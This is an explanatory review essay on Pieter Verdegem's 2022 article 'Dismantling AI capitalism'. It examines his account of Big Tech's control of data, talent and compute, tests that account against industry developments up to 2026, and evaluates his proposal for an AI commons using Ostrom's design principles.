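# Pieter Verdegem's "Dismantling AI capitalism" and the commons as an alternative

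## What is the article, and what ideas does it start from?

*Dismantling AI capitalism* (2022) is an article by Pieter Verdegem, a media scholar at the University of Westminster in London, about who owns artificial intelligence and who ought to own it. Verdegem argues that a handful of technology companies dominate AI because they control the large stores of data, computing power and rare skills needed to build it. He calls the resulting economy "AI capitalism". The companies, which he calls "Big Tech", are Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft in the United States and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in China. He writes that because they can shut others out of these resources, they get to decide how AI develops and how it affects society. As a remedy, he proposes the commons, in which a community holds a resource together and sets the rules for its use.

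The journal *AI & Society* received the manuscript on 4 September 2021, accepted it on 11 March 2022 and published it online on 9 April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The print version is in volume 39 (2024), pages 727–737, so citations may give either 2022 or 2024. The article uses "GPT" throughout to mean "general-purpose technology", not a language model.

The journal published this conceptual essay under the label "Open Forum". Verdegem reports no study of his own. His figures come from a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, a count of start-up acquisitions by the research firm CB Insights, and stock-market values from a financial data site. He takes most of the theory from the nearly eighty works he cites, so a reader who doubts a particular step will usually have to check the work cited for it.

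### Verdegem's earlier work

Verdegem took his doctorate in communication sciences at Ghent University, according to the University of Westminster's profile, *Dr Pieter Verdegem*. He worked at Uppsala University in Sweden in 2011–12 and then taught at Ghent until 2016. In his early papers, he measured how satisfied people were with online government services, profiled people who did not use new technology, and studied Twitter during Belgian elections. These papers had little to do with capitalism. In 2013 he wrote a critical analysis of Swedish technology policy with Christian Fuchs, a theorist of digital capitalism who later edited the series in which Verdegem's book on AI appeared.

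By the end of that decade he was asking what might replace the digital economy he criticised. His review essay *Digital Capitalism* (2019) discussed three books on digital labour. Nick Dyer-Witheford's was about computing and the global working class, and Jack Linchuan Qiu's compared conditions at Foxconn, which manufactures for Apple, with the slave trade. Trebor Scholz's proposed "platform cooperatives", services built like Uber or Airbnb but owned by unions, cities or other kinds of cooperative. Verdegem shared their aims but was less sure how to achieve them. He cited Rosa Luxemburg's objection that workers' cooperatives sell in the same markets as capitalist firms, so the members must either drive themselves as hard as an employer would or see the cooperative dissolve. He also doubted that governments were a more reliable alternative, because Bob Jessop and David Harvey argue that the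 modern state tends to side with business. He turned instead to the commons, an idea he took from the economist Massimo De Angelis. The 2022 article keeps the commons and recommends cooperatives and public investment alongside it, but Verdegem does not return to his 2019 objections.

Verdegem turned to AI in *AI for Everyone?* (2021), a collection of essays he edited. In the introduction, he reviewed the national AI strategies of China and the United States, the European Union's guidelines for "trustworthy AI", the "AI for good" programmes of Google and Microsoft, and sets of principles from expert groups. He found that they all describe what good AI would be like but do not address who has the power to bring it about.

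Verdegem listed several weaknesses in AI ethics, though he did not dismiss it. A few rich regions write most of the guidelines, the technology changes faster than the committees work, and companies can use a display of ethics to delay regulation. There is also no agreed way to turn principles into policy. He called for a "radical democratisation" of AI rather than more principles, but he also proposed three of his own, adapted from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright: AI should be accessible to everyone, represent everyone and benefit everyone. These are open to his own criticism of other lists of principles, because they don't settle who would own the data and the machines, a question he tries to answer in the 2022 article.

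### Critical political economy

Verdegem turned to critical political economy, a tradition in media research that asks who owns and controls communication systems and who gains from them. Adam Smith, David Ricardo and others used "political economy", an older name than "economics", for the study of how societies produce and share out wealth, with politics and morals included. As Jonathan Hardy explains in *Critical Political Economy of the Media* (2014), later "neoclassical" economists narrowed the subject to supply and demand in markets and set history, politics and ethics aside. Scholars who still asked the wider questions kept the older name. In *The Political Economy of Communication*, Vincent Mosco argues that the main difference between the two fields is that political economists treat power as central to society, while economics has largely ignored it.

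Scholars disagree about when the approach reached the study of media. Mosco dates it to the 1940s, Hardy to the late 1960s and Verdegem to the 1970s. Verdegem counts among the founding texts *For a Political Economy of Mass Communications* (1973), an essay in which the British researchers Graham Murdock and Peter Golding proposed studying media as commodities that capitalist industries produce. In *Large corporations and the control of the communications industries*, Murdock later added that these are "peculiar commodities". They are goods like canned fruit or insurance, but they also shape how their buyers see the world, so whoever controls a newspaper group has a kind of influence that the owner of a cannery lacks. In a 1978 chapter, since translated as *Ideologija in množični mediji*, Golding and Murdock took up the separate question of how far ownership actually affects what media do.

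The article takes most of its vocabulary from Karl Marx, who distinguished a thing's use value, or its usefulness to the person who has it, from its exchange value, or what it is worth in a market. Commodification turns something people value for its use into something a seller values for its price. Mosco's example is a story that friends enjoy telling, which someone makes into a film or novel to sell. Verdegem extends the idea to friendships, conversations and shopping habits, which platforms record as data and profit from.

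Marx's other large contribution was his theory of class, which holds that owners grow rich on the surplus workers produce beyond their wages, so inequality is built into capitalist production. Class plays a smaller part in Verdegem's article than its Marxist roots might suggest. He mentions the badly paid workers behind AI systems, but he most often contrasts a few companies with everybody else.

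Here Verdegem is closer to the broader side of critical political economy, a tradition not confined to Marxists or even socialists. Hardy describes its lasting values as liberal and democratic, such as free speech, political participation and social justice. Mosco identifies a second source of the tradition in institutional economics, which studies how large corporations and governments influence markets to their own advantage. Verdegem, whose definition of the approach closely follows Hardy's, uses both the Marxian and institutional strands. His account of data as a commodity is Marxian, but his account of market dominance doesn't depend on it, and an antitrust lawyer with no interest in Marx could largely accept it.

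Verdegem also writes in a "critical" tradition, whose scholars openly judge economic arrangements against standards such as fairness. He therefore starts from the view that a great concentration of power is harmful. He spends little time on what size might make possible, such as whether a smaller organisation could afford the most expensive systems.

### General-purpose technology and the public utility

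Verdegem works in a tradition that grew up around newspapers and broadcasting, and he draws on the economics of innovation to explain why it should address machine learning. He takes his definition of a general-purpose technology from the economist Timothy Bresnahan. Such a technology is widely used, can go on improving, and enables innovation in many different sectors. His examples are steam power, electricity and the internet. He asserts in a single sentence that AI is one too, citing the economist Manuel Trajtenberg for the general idea, but does not go through the three criteria one at a time.

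Such technologies disrupt whole economies, because each wave of improvement leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Verdegem says economists describe the outcome in terms of winners, the people and firms attached to the new technology, and losers, who cannot benefit from it. He objects that this only records the division, when a society could act on it. Electricity and the internet became so important that people began to debate regulating them and no longer wanted to leave them to the market alone. Verdegem proposes thinking of AI in the same way, as a public utility. He thought the COVID-19 pandemic, when much of daily life came to depend on a few digital platforms, made the case more urgent.

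The step from "general-purpose technology" to "public utility" is an analogy, and the three marks of a general-purpose technology don't give it enough support. They establish that a technology matters to nearly everyone, but not that markets will supply it badly. Steam engines also meet the definition, and a mill owner could buy one. The usual argument for treating electricity differently is that a town has room for only one grid, which leaves customers dependent on whoever runs it. So the utility argument for AI also depends on the claim that control over AI is concentrated and will stay that way, which Verdegem spends most of the article defending. Even then, the analogy supports public oversight more directly than common ownership, since in many countries private companies supply electricity under a regulator.

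### Three senses of "AI"

Verdegem has to define AI before he can ask who owns it. He uses a distinction from Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021), in which "AI" refers at once to technical approaches, social practices and industrial infrastructures. In *AI for Everyone?*, he had already credited this distinction to a lecture Crawford gave in 2018.

Today the technical approaches are mostly forms of machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by finding statistical patterns in large amounts of data. Earlier "expert systems" followed rules written by human specialists and could not handle the complexity of most real problems. Crawford uses "social practices" to mean the human work of classification behind these systems. Someone decides which categories a program will sort people or pictures into, and those decisions affect who is represented fairly. The industrial infrastructures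 are the data sets, algorithms and computing power that everything else depends on.

In 2021 Verdegem had linked the classification sense to questions of political power and the infrastructure sense to questions of economic power. In 2022 he concentrates on infrastructure for two reasons. First, a study that follows technology, beliefs and industry all at once may lose sight of how few companies are in charge. Second, infrastructure influences the other two senses, since whoever owns the computers and the data has a say in how systems classify people and which techniques researchers pursue next.

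The second reason is a causal claim, and Verdegem gives no detailed example of it in the article. The closest he comes is in his earlier book, where he recounts how Google fired Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for work on racial bias in facial recognition, in December 2020, after she sent an internal email accusing the company of silencing marginalised voices. The episode suggests that an owner of infrastructure can also affect who gets to criticise the classifications. But one dispute at one company cannot show that common ownership would produce fairer categories, and a publicly owned system could sort people just as badly.

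### After the financial crisis

Verdegem argues that AI capitalism rose after the 2007–08 financial crisis, when a political change and a technological one came together. The economist Guy Standing describes the political change as a move from neoliberalism to rentier capitalism. Neoliberalism promotes free markets and privatisation, and rewrites labour law to make workers more flexible. Under rentier capitalism, a term Verdegem takes from Standing and Brett Christophers, the wealthy increase their share of existing wealth without helping to create more.

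Rent in this sense is income from controlling an asset that other people need. A landlord who charges more for an unchanged flat collects it, and so does a company that raises its prices because customers have nowhere else to go. Verdegem contrasts rent with value creation, which the economist Mariana Mazzucato defines as using resources to produce new goods and services. The distinction is harder to apply in practice. A firm that builds a data centre and hires out the machines is producing something useful, but it may also be charging extra because it has few rivals. The article gives no method for working out how much of the price is rent.

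The technological change was the spread of the internet, social media, connected devices and AI from the early 2000s onwards. Verdegem calls the two developments separate but related, and does not claim that one caused the other. The crisis cannot have started the rise of platforms, since his own table of companies dates Amazon to 1994, Google to 1998 and Facebook to 2004. His claim in *AI for Everyone?* that platforms grew into giants during the years of crisis and austerity is easier to defend. Nick Srnicek's *Platform Capitalism*, one of his main sources, goes further back. According to Niels van Doorn's *Review of Nick Srnicek (2016). Platform Capitalism*, Srnicek connects platforms to the economic downturn of the 1970s, the collapse of the dot-com boom and the aftermath of 2008.

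Other writers had already named this economy after its platforms, its data or, in Shoshana Zuboff's case, its surveillance of users. Verdegem prefers "AI capitalism" because he sees a new logic of commodification that also changes labour and production. He takes the term from Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, who reserve it for a later phase with far more advanced and autonomous machines. They call the world of cloud computing, platforms and big data "actually-existing AI capitalism". Verdegem mentions the distinction in a footnote but uses "AI capitalism" for the present. Most of what he describes belongs to their earlier phase, and he writes much more about who owns AI than about how it affects people's work.

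## How does the article explain the concentration of AI in a few firms, and has that held up?

Verdegem attributes Big Tech's dominance to a self-reinforcing cycle. Companies that run popular online services gather data that others can't get, and they spend their profits on scarce specialists and compute. They use these resources to build better products, which bring in more users and more data. Once a company dominates its market, it closes off access to what it holds. In his view, only Big Tech can afford to collect the data, hire the specialists and upgrade the machines at the same time. Events since 2022 have supported his claims about compute more clearly than those about data, and two of the leading AI companies are not on his list.

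### Data

The explanation starts with platforms, the search engines, shops and social networks that connect different groups of users and can record what they do. Verdegem links commodification to "datafication", which means quantifying parts of life that nobody had measured before. Platforms also have network effects. A social network, for example, becomes more useful to each member as more people join. Data strengthens this effect because more users leave more data, which the company uses to improve the service and attract even more users. Drawing on Srnicek, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the economist Hal Varian, Verdegem argues that AI has a similar loop, in which more data makes better models, which bring in users who supply more data.

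Verdegem describes data as a raw material, because companies train models on it, and as a commodity, because users produce it through their activity on a platform. Following the scholar Jathan Sadowski, he also calls it capital, a stock that a company builds up because it expects a return. Treating data as capital helps explain what the writer Evgeny Morozov calls "data extractivism", in which technology companies launch products to collect data and make their money from that data elsewhere.

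Verdegem bases his objection to all this on Mazzucato's contrast between creating value and extracting it. In her account, extraction means moving existing resources around and gaining disproportionately from the trade. Data extraction is a special case, in which a company takes people's data without meaningful consent or fair compensation.

The loop describes a search engine better than a language model. A search engine learns from its own users' clicks, which its rivals can't see, whereas a language model learns mostly from text that people published for other reasons, which a company with no users can also copy. OpenAI had no large consumer service when it trained the first model behind ChatGPT. Companies can also lose a lead in data. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) point out in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that AI companies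 train on scraped and sometimes pirated material, and that other companies then try to train on the output of the leading models.

Vincent and his co-authors still expect concentration, but for a different reason. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and the gains go to whoever is large enough to gather and process it. On this account, the capacity to use data is scarce, so Verdegem's argument would depend much less on data and much more on compute.

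Verdegem's idea of extraction fits language models better than the loop does. Most of the people who wrote the training text never agreed to its use and received nothing for it, although some publishers have since sold licences. His contrast between extracting value and creating it is less clear-cut, because a company that trains on unpaid text and sells a useful coding assistant does both.

If the loop were strong, the company with the most users should be pulling away from the rest. OpenAI has around a billion users, but *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought it was losing ChatGPT's early lead to Google and Anthropic. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) says that OpenAI's annualised revenue was 77% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue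 had grown more than twelvefold. The number of users alone has not decided which company leads, but a loop of some kind may still exist. Records of programmers at work may improve a model more than a much larger number of casual chats, and Anthropic sells heavily to programmers.

### Talent

Verdegem says the leading companies have competed harder for machine-learning specialists since about 2015, mainly by buying start-ups. CB Insights counted 29 AI acquisitions by Apple since 2010, 15 by Google, 13 by Microsoft, 12 by Facebook and 7 by Amazon. The best-known is Google's purchase of DeepMind, the London company whose AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Verdegem adds that many small AI firms either look for a profitable niche or hope one of the giants will buy them. The result is a divide between specialists who can ask for enormous salaries and the poorly paid people who do the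 hidden work behind AI systems.

Acquisition counts are a poor guide to which firms lead in AI. Apple bought nearly twice as many companies as Google but has not become one of the main developers of advanced models. The counts also give DeepMind the same weight as a start-up with a handful of engineers, and leave out investments, which have since become at least as important. Amazon made the fewest acquisitions of the five firms, but it put $50 billion into OpenAI in a funding round announced in OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

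AI companies have continued to compete for talent. When Meta turned towards advanced AI in late 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers "enormous compensation packages" and delivered soup to them by hand, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's growth. Spending on this scale favours rich companies, but researchers, unlike data centres, can leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and within five years it was competing with OpenAI for the lead.

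Companies can also draw on researchers they don't employ. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), the economist Cecilia Rikap says Amazon, Microsoft and Google carry out around 90% of their research jointly with outside organisations. She argues that Google and Microsoft have the greatest capacity to control the universities and public institutes working on advanced AI. If she is right, counting only the people these companies hire and the firms they acquire understates their influence over AI research.

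### Compute

Verdegem relies on two sources to explain the concentration of compute. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed found a "compute divide" in 2020 separating large technology firms and elite universities from smaller companies and less wealthy universities. Srnicek argued that the owners of AI infrastructure become global rentiers because smaller firms have to use their machines and the owners keep control over what happens on them. Verdegem adds that this concentration might weaken the development of AI.

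Ownership has become more concentrated since then. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* gives Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Four of the five are on Verdegem's list. The estimate converts different chips into a common unit, the Nvidia H100, by their top speed, so it reflects their usefulness only roughly, and it misses some owners. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

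The companies that own the machines are often not the ones that build the best-known models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Main source of hardware | On Verdegem's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from cloud companies | No |
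| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | Yes |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from cloud companies | No |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its own data centres | No |

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap, so either may have been ahead. The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and cloud customers, advertising systems and smaller developers used the rest.

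OpenAI and Anthropic therefore rent their computing infrastructure, as Srnicek would have predicted, though on a very large scale. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips, data centres and similar infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. No university could pay that, so the divide that Ahmed and Wahed described has widened, and even elite universities can no longer afford the largest projects.

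There are also signs of rent. By May 2026, the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year because supply was tight. When Anthropic sells its models through another company's cloud, it pays for the computing capacity and gives up a share of the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A developer may also lack control over those machines, which would prevent it from using them for its own research. However, part of the revenue share may simply pay for access to the cloud company's customers.

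AI companies that rent computing capacity have some choice of supplier. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and in 2026 it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data-centre capacity belonging to a direct competitor, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). High prices also encourage construction. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital investment that year. This will add to the supply, but most of the new capacity will belong to companies that already own the most.

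### What stock-market values can show

Verdegem sums up the outcome with a table of eight companies' stock market values at the end of April in five different years. The figures below are in billions of dollars. The last column, which is not in his table, gives the increase up to 2021.

| Company | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 168 | 387 | 900 | 841 | 1,577 | 9 times |
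| Apple | 238 | 750 | 940 | 1,227 | 2,194 | 9 times |
| Facebook | – | 230 | 556 | 521 | 922 | 4 times since 2015 |
| Amazon | 63 | 197 | 954 | 1,154 | 1,749 | 28 times |
| Microsoft | 270 | 387 | 995 | 1,320 | 1,899 | 7 times |
| Baidu | 22 | 77 | 58 | 33 | 73 | 3 times |
| Alibaba | – | 212 | 484 | 540 | 626 | 3 times since 2015 |
| Tencent | 37 | 198 | 473 | 510 | 764 | 21 times |

Most of these companies grew enormously, but Baidu's value fell from $77 billion in 2015 to $33 billion in 2020 and had still not quite recovered a year later. Verdegem also writes that the companies' value grew exponentially from the start of the pandemic. Google and Facebook were worth slightly less in April 2020 than a year earlier, and the large rises came over the following twelve months, which is too short a period to establish exponential growth.

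More importantly, market value is a weak measure of power over AI. A share price reflects the profits investors expect from everything a company does, and it also moves with interest rates and investor sentiment. Apple is at the top of the table mainly because it sells phones. Verdegem treats the rising values as a sign that data made these companies extremely profitable, but the table doesn't show profits or how much of each company's income comes from AI or data rather than from products like groceries and office software.

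Stock-market value could not have picked out OpenAI, because private companies have none. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the spring of 2026, when it was still losing money, and at $1.25 trillion in November. Such valuations reflect investors' hopes for the company's future.

### Enclosure and OpenAI

Verdegem expected "winner-take-all" markets. His examples were Google, which had almost a monopoly of online search; Amazon and Alibaba, which dominated online shopping; and Facebook and Tencent, which dominated social networking in the United States and China. But these firms won separate markets. Those that build language models compete in the same market, and so far none has taken all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all close to the front. "Oligopoly", a word Verdegem also uses, describes this better than "monopoly".

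The last step in Verdegem's explanation is enclosure, in which a company that already dominates a market restricts access to its data and makes it harder for users to move to a competitor. His example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit that promised to share its research and was, by the time he wrote, "dominated by corporate investors, including Microsoft". The example doesn't quite match the definition, because OpenAI had no monopoly in early 2022 and had mainly closed off its research. It better illustrates a wider process in which work begun for the public ends up in private hands.

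Later events fit that process well. OpenAI's *Our structure* dates the nonprofit to 2015 and its first for-profit subsidiary to 2019. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission alongside profit. At that point the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Under the old structure, any profit above 100 times an investor's stake would have gone to the nonprofit. The new structure removed that limit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

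In 2026 OpenAI raised much more outside money, in a round that eventually reached $122 billion. Amazon put in $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank put in $30 billion each. In April, OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their exclusive arrangement, which left OpenAI freer to work with other companies, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). In May a judge dismissed Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business after a jury found that he had sued too late, so the court did not settle whether the conversion was proper. OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing in June and plans to go public in 2027.

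Formal control of the company is separate from ownership. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. How independently it uses this power is harder to judge, because when the new structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued on the day of the filing that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI. Verdegem shares this aim but proposes common ownership, whereas Altman wants to distribute the technology widely.

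### Companies missing from the list

OpenAI and Anthropic pose the most obvious problem for Verdegem's list. His article mentions OpenAI only as an example of enclosure and doesn't mention Anthropic. Neither company began with a platform's data or its own data centres. Their success suggests that a newcomer with enough talent and outside capital can become a leading AI company, which he thought very difficult. But both still depend on companies on his list, which provided much of their capital and provide much of their compute. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with chips, and Microsoft and Amazon own shares in OpenAI.

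The pair could themselves become a new centre of concentration. They used roughly 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their use kept growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% of it within five years. This is an illustration, since money or chips might run out first.

The article's neglect of Nvidia is more serious. Verdegem mentions it once, with IBM, Intel and Salesforce, among companies trying to establish themselves in AI. It has since become the most valuable company in the world, and all the largest cloud companies except Google depend mainly on its chips. His account of compute starts with the owners of data centres and leaves out the companies that design and make the hardware inside them.

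Rikap nevertheless leaves Nvidia out of her group of "rulers". She told Green European Journal that it controls one market, chip design, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google can observe and influence businesses across the economy through their clouds. Nvidia also depends on a few customers. Epoch AI notes that, by Nvidia's own disclosures, four or five of them have provided about half of its data-centre revenue. But Nvidia is trying to build its own cloud, and Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, cite its purchase of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models.

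Chinese developers also complicate the argument. Companies such as DeepSeek publish "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these have trailed the leading closed models by about four months since January 2026. Chinese developers have come this close with less hardware. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. That compares only two sites, but it suggests that models can be fairly close in ability despite a large gap in compute. An open-weight model is also hard to enclose, because its developer can't take back the copies that people have downloaded.

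### Matching and leading

Falling costs seem to weaken Verdegem's case further. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Training a model of the same ability also takes about six times less compute each year, according to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

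All these figures measure the cost of matching something that already exists. They explain why a small company can soon afford what only a giant could do a year or two earlier, and why open models that run on a home computer trail the best by a year or less. But the cost of being first has been rising. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in AI ability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders' estimates were usually too high. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

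The two statements are compatible because the final training run is only part of a company's computing costs. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that these used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Serving customers takes a great deal more compute. So a company might train a leading model fairly cheaply and still need a huge stock of chips to work out how to train it and then to run it for customers.

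How much this matters for Verdegem's argument depends on whether people need the best model. A model as good as last year's best may be enough for summarising documents, and many suppliers offer one. But only a few firms are still in a position to decide what AI will be able to do next, which is the power he worries about most.

Kaltheuner and Saari report that many customers already find open-weight models good enough, and they describe two ways the market might develop. Models could become interchangeable, with profits going to the owners of chips and clouds, much as Srnicek expected. Or the leading developers could build their products so deeply into customers' work that leaving becomes too expensive, a possibility they take from the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur. That would be enclosure in Verdegem's sense, achieved without exclusive data. Large buyers could resist it by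 insisting on software that lets them switch suppliers, but they will have alternatives only if someone with enough money keeps training open models and giving them away.

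## What would an AI commons consist of, and could it work?

Verdegem proposes that society hold the data, compute and expertise behind AI in common, so that alternatives to Big Tech don't depend on a company's willingness to give models away. The idea comes from a long debate about how people share land, water and fish, and it applies better to data than to chips.

### From pastures to knowledge

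In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding animals until there is nothing left to graze. Hardin called this the "tragedy of the commons" and concluded that only private ownership or outside control could prevent it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered Hardin with field studies of irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and alpine pastures that their users had managed successfully for generations. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that Hardin had described a resource without rules, whereas these communities decided who could use the resource and how much they could take.

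Knowledge doesn't run out like grass, since one person can copy a data set without leaving less for the next. Charlotte Hess and Ostrom argued in 2007 that it can still be a commons, because the work and equipment that keep it usable are limited. Somebody has to check the data, document it and pay for storage. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler had already explained how volunteers can produce such resources without a company to direct them. His "commons-based peer production" works best when people can divide a job into small pieces and combine the results with little effort. Free software suits this method well, but training a large model doesn't, because it needs many chips working closely together.

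Verdegem draws on this research but defines the commons more loosely than Ostrom did, as resources "accessible to all members of society". Read literally, that definition is closer to Hardin's open pasture than to the fisheries Ostrom studied. The difference hardly matters for text that anyone can copy, but a data centre with unlimited public access would quickly run out of capacity.

### What Verdegem proposes

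He begins with data. In the definition he borrows from Francesca Bria, a data commons is a shared resource that citizens can contribute to and use with few or no intellectual-property restrictions. DECODE, a European project on personal data, made three demands that he adopts:

- Data projects should be more transparent and accountable, so that people can trust them.
- Individuals should have more power to decide how others collect and use their data.
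- Society should get more value from data as a common good, while protecting privacy and keeping the terms of use fair.

The second demand can get in the way of the third, because a shared data set becomes less useful as more people withhold their records.

His main practical suggestion is the data trust, in which a third party controls people's data and allows its use only for agreed purposes. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, whom he cites, imagined many trusts with different terms. People could choose one and leave if it served them badly, and the trustees would have a legal duty to act in their interest.

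A trust can bargain only if companies can't get the data elsewhere, and developers have already copied much of the text they want from the internet. To get round this, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed a national trust that would scrape the internet itself, license the result to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and check that they trained on nothing else. Some of the money could go to artists, as a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs does. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the plan needs a great deal of political will and that developers might avoid it by training on text written by other models. The national trust would be closer to a state agency than to the trusts Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind, since nobody could move their data to a competing trust.

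Verdegem wants governments to pool money for national or international computing facilities that universities, companies and interest groups could use. Against the complaint that public investment stifles innovation, he cites examples from Mazzucato. Government money backed the technologies behind the iPhone's GPS, touch screen and Siri, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the work behind Google's search algorithm. Apple and Google ended up with the products, however, so the examples support public investment better than they support a commons. A public computing centre would need conditions on what its users do with the results. *Public AI*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends such conditions and says that those who benefit should follow the same principles of openness and shared governance.

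Verdegem also writes about a commons approach to "human capital", which in practice means more money for universities to keep their researchers and for public IT services to outsource less. However useful, this is ordinary public spending. Researchers can't be owned jointly by a community the way computers can, and they remain free to take better offers.

In Verdegem's proposal, common ownership and democratic governance are meant to unite the parts of the AI commons. His models are the regulators of electricity, post, broadcasting and telecommunications, platform cooperatives, and cooperatives in which several kinds of members share decisions. He also adopts the idea of AI as a "communal utility" from Dyer-Witheford and colleagues, who want communities and workers to help decide which work to automate. This is the most ambitious part of the proposal, because owning a share in a data centre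 would not necessarily give a town a say in whether its hospital replaces the receptionists.

### Who would be in charge?

Public and collective ownership put different people in charge, though Verdegem writes of "common/public" compute and "public and collective ownership" as if the words meant much the same. Ministers answer to voters for a state-owned data centre, while a cooperative answers to its members and may exclude everyone else. In Ostrom's kind of commons, the users make the rules, whoever holds the legal title. Fuchs (2021), in *The Digital Commons and the Digital Public Sphere*, does separate public services from cooperatives and other civil-society organisations. The choice matters most when the groups disagree. For example, a government might want to reserve chips for defence when the researchers using them would rather study disease.

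A regulated private company might also serve everybody, as with electricity, so Verdegem needs a reason to prefer common ownership to the usual remedies for monopoly. He discusses competition law briefly, arguing that breaking up the tech giants might backfire because a social network's strength is that it connects everyone.

That is a fair point about Facebook, but it applies only weakly to language models and not at all to cloud computing, where an Amazon customer loses nothing if other customers leave. A court could separate Amazon's cloud business from its shop without cutting users off from each other. Verdegem could have made a better argument from his own premises, which is that several smaller companies would still extract data and charge rent, and none would have to consult the public. Even then, governments could use competition law and build public alternatives at the same time.

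Verdegem's argument is milder than the "dismantling" in his title suggests. He cites Antonios Broumas for the view that the commons could transform or replace capitalism, and De Angelis for the more modest view that it can respond to capitalism's excesses. De Angelis's book has "the transformation to postcapitalism" in its subtitle, so he may be less moderate than the article implies. Verdegem then says that a commons can exist alongside capitalist firms and trade with them. If the two are to coexist, the commons needs protection from these much richer firms, and Verdegem gives no plan for that. He doesn't say who would pay, who would count as a member or how a new institution would compete with the companies that already have the chips and the customers.

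### Testing two cases against Ostrom's rules

Ostrom looked for what long-lasting commons had in common and arrived at eight design principles, which Garrido-Merchán applies to AI.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the shared resource is and who may use it |
| Fair and suitable rules | Rules fit local conditions, and what people take matches what they put in |
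| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them |
| Monitoring | Those who check on use are users themselves or answer to them |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence |
| Conflict resolution | Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply |
| Right to organise | The government lets members make their own rules |
| Nested organisation | In a large system, smaller bodies run their own affairs within bigger ones |

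The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the nearest US equivalent to Verdegem's public compute. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers and educators access to computing, data and models. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states by September 2026.

Garrido-Merchán rates public compute highly for monitoring, official recognition and nested organisation, but poorly for collective choice, because administrators decide who is eligible and how much they get. These ratings are one scholar's judgement of published accounts, but the official terms support the criticism about collective choice. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) requires a new operations centre to set up a User Forum that elects its own chair and board.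 Users can tell the centre what they need, but a federal office keeps oversight.

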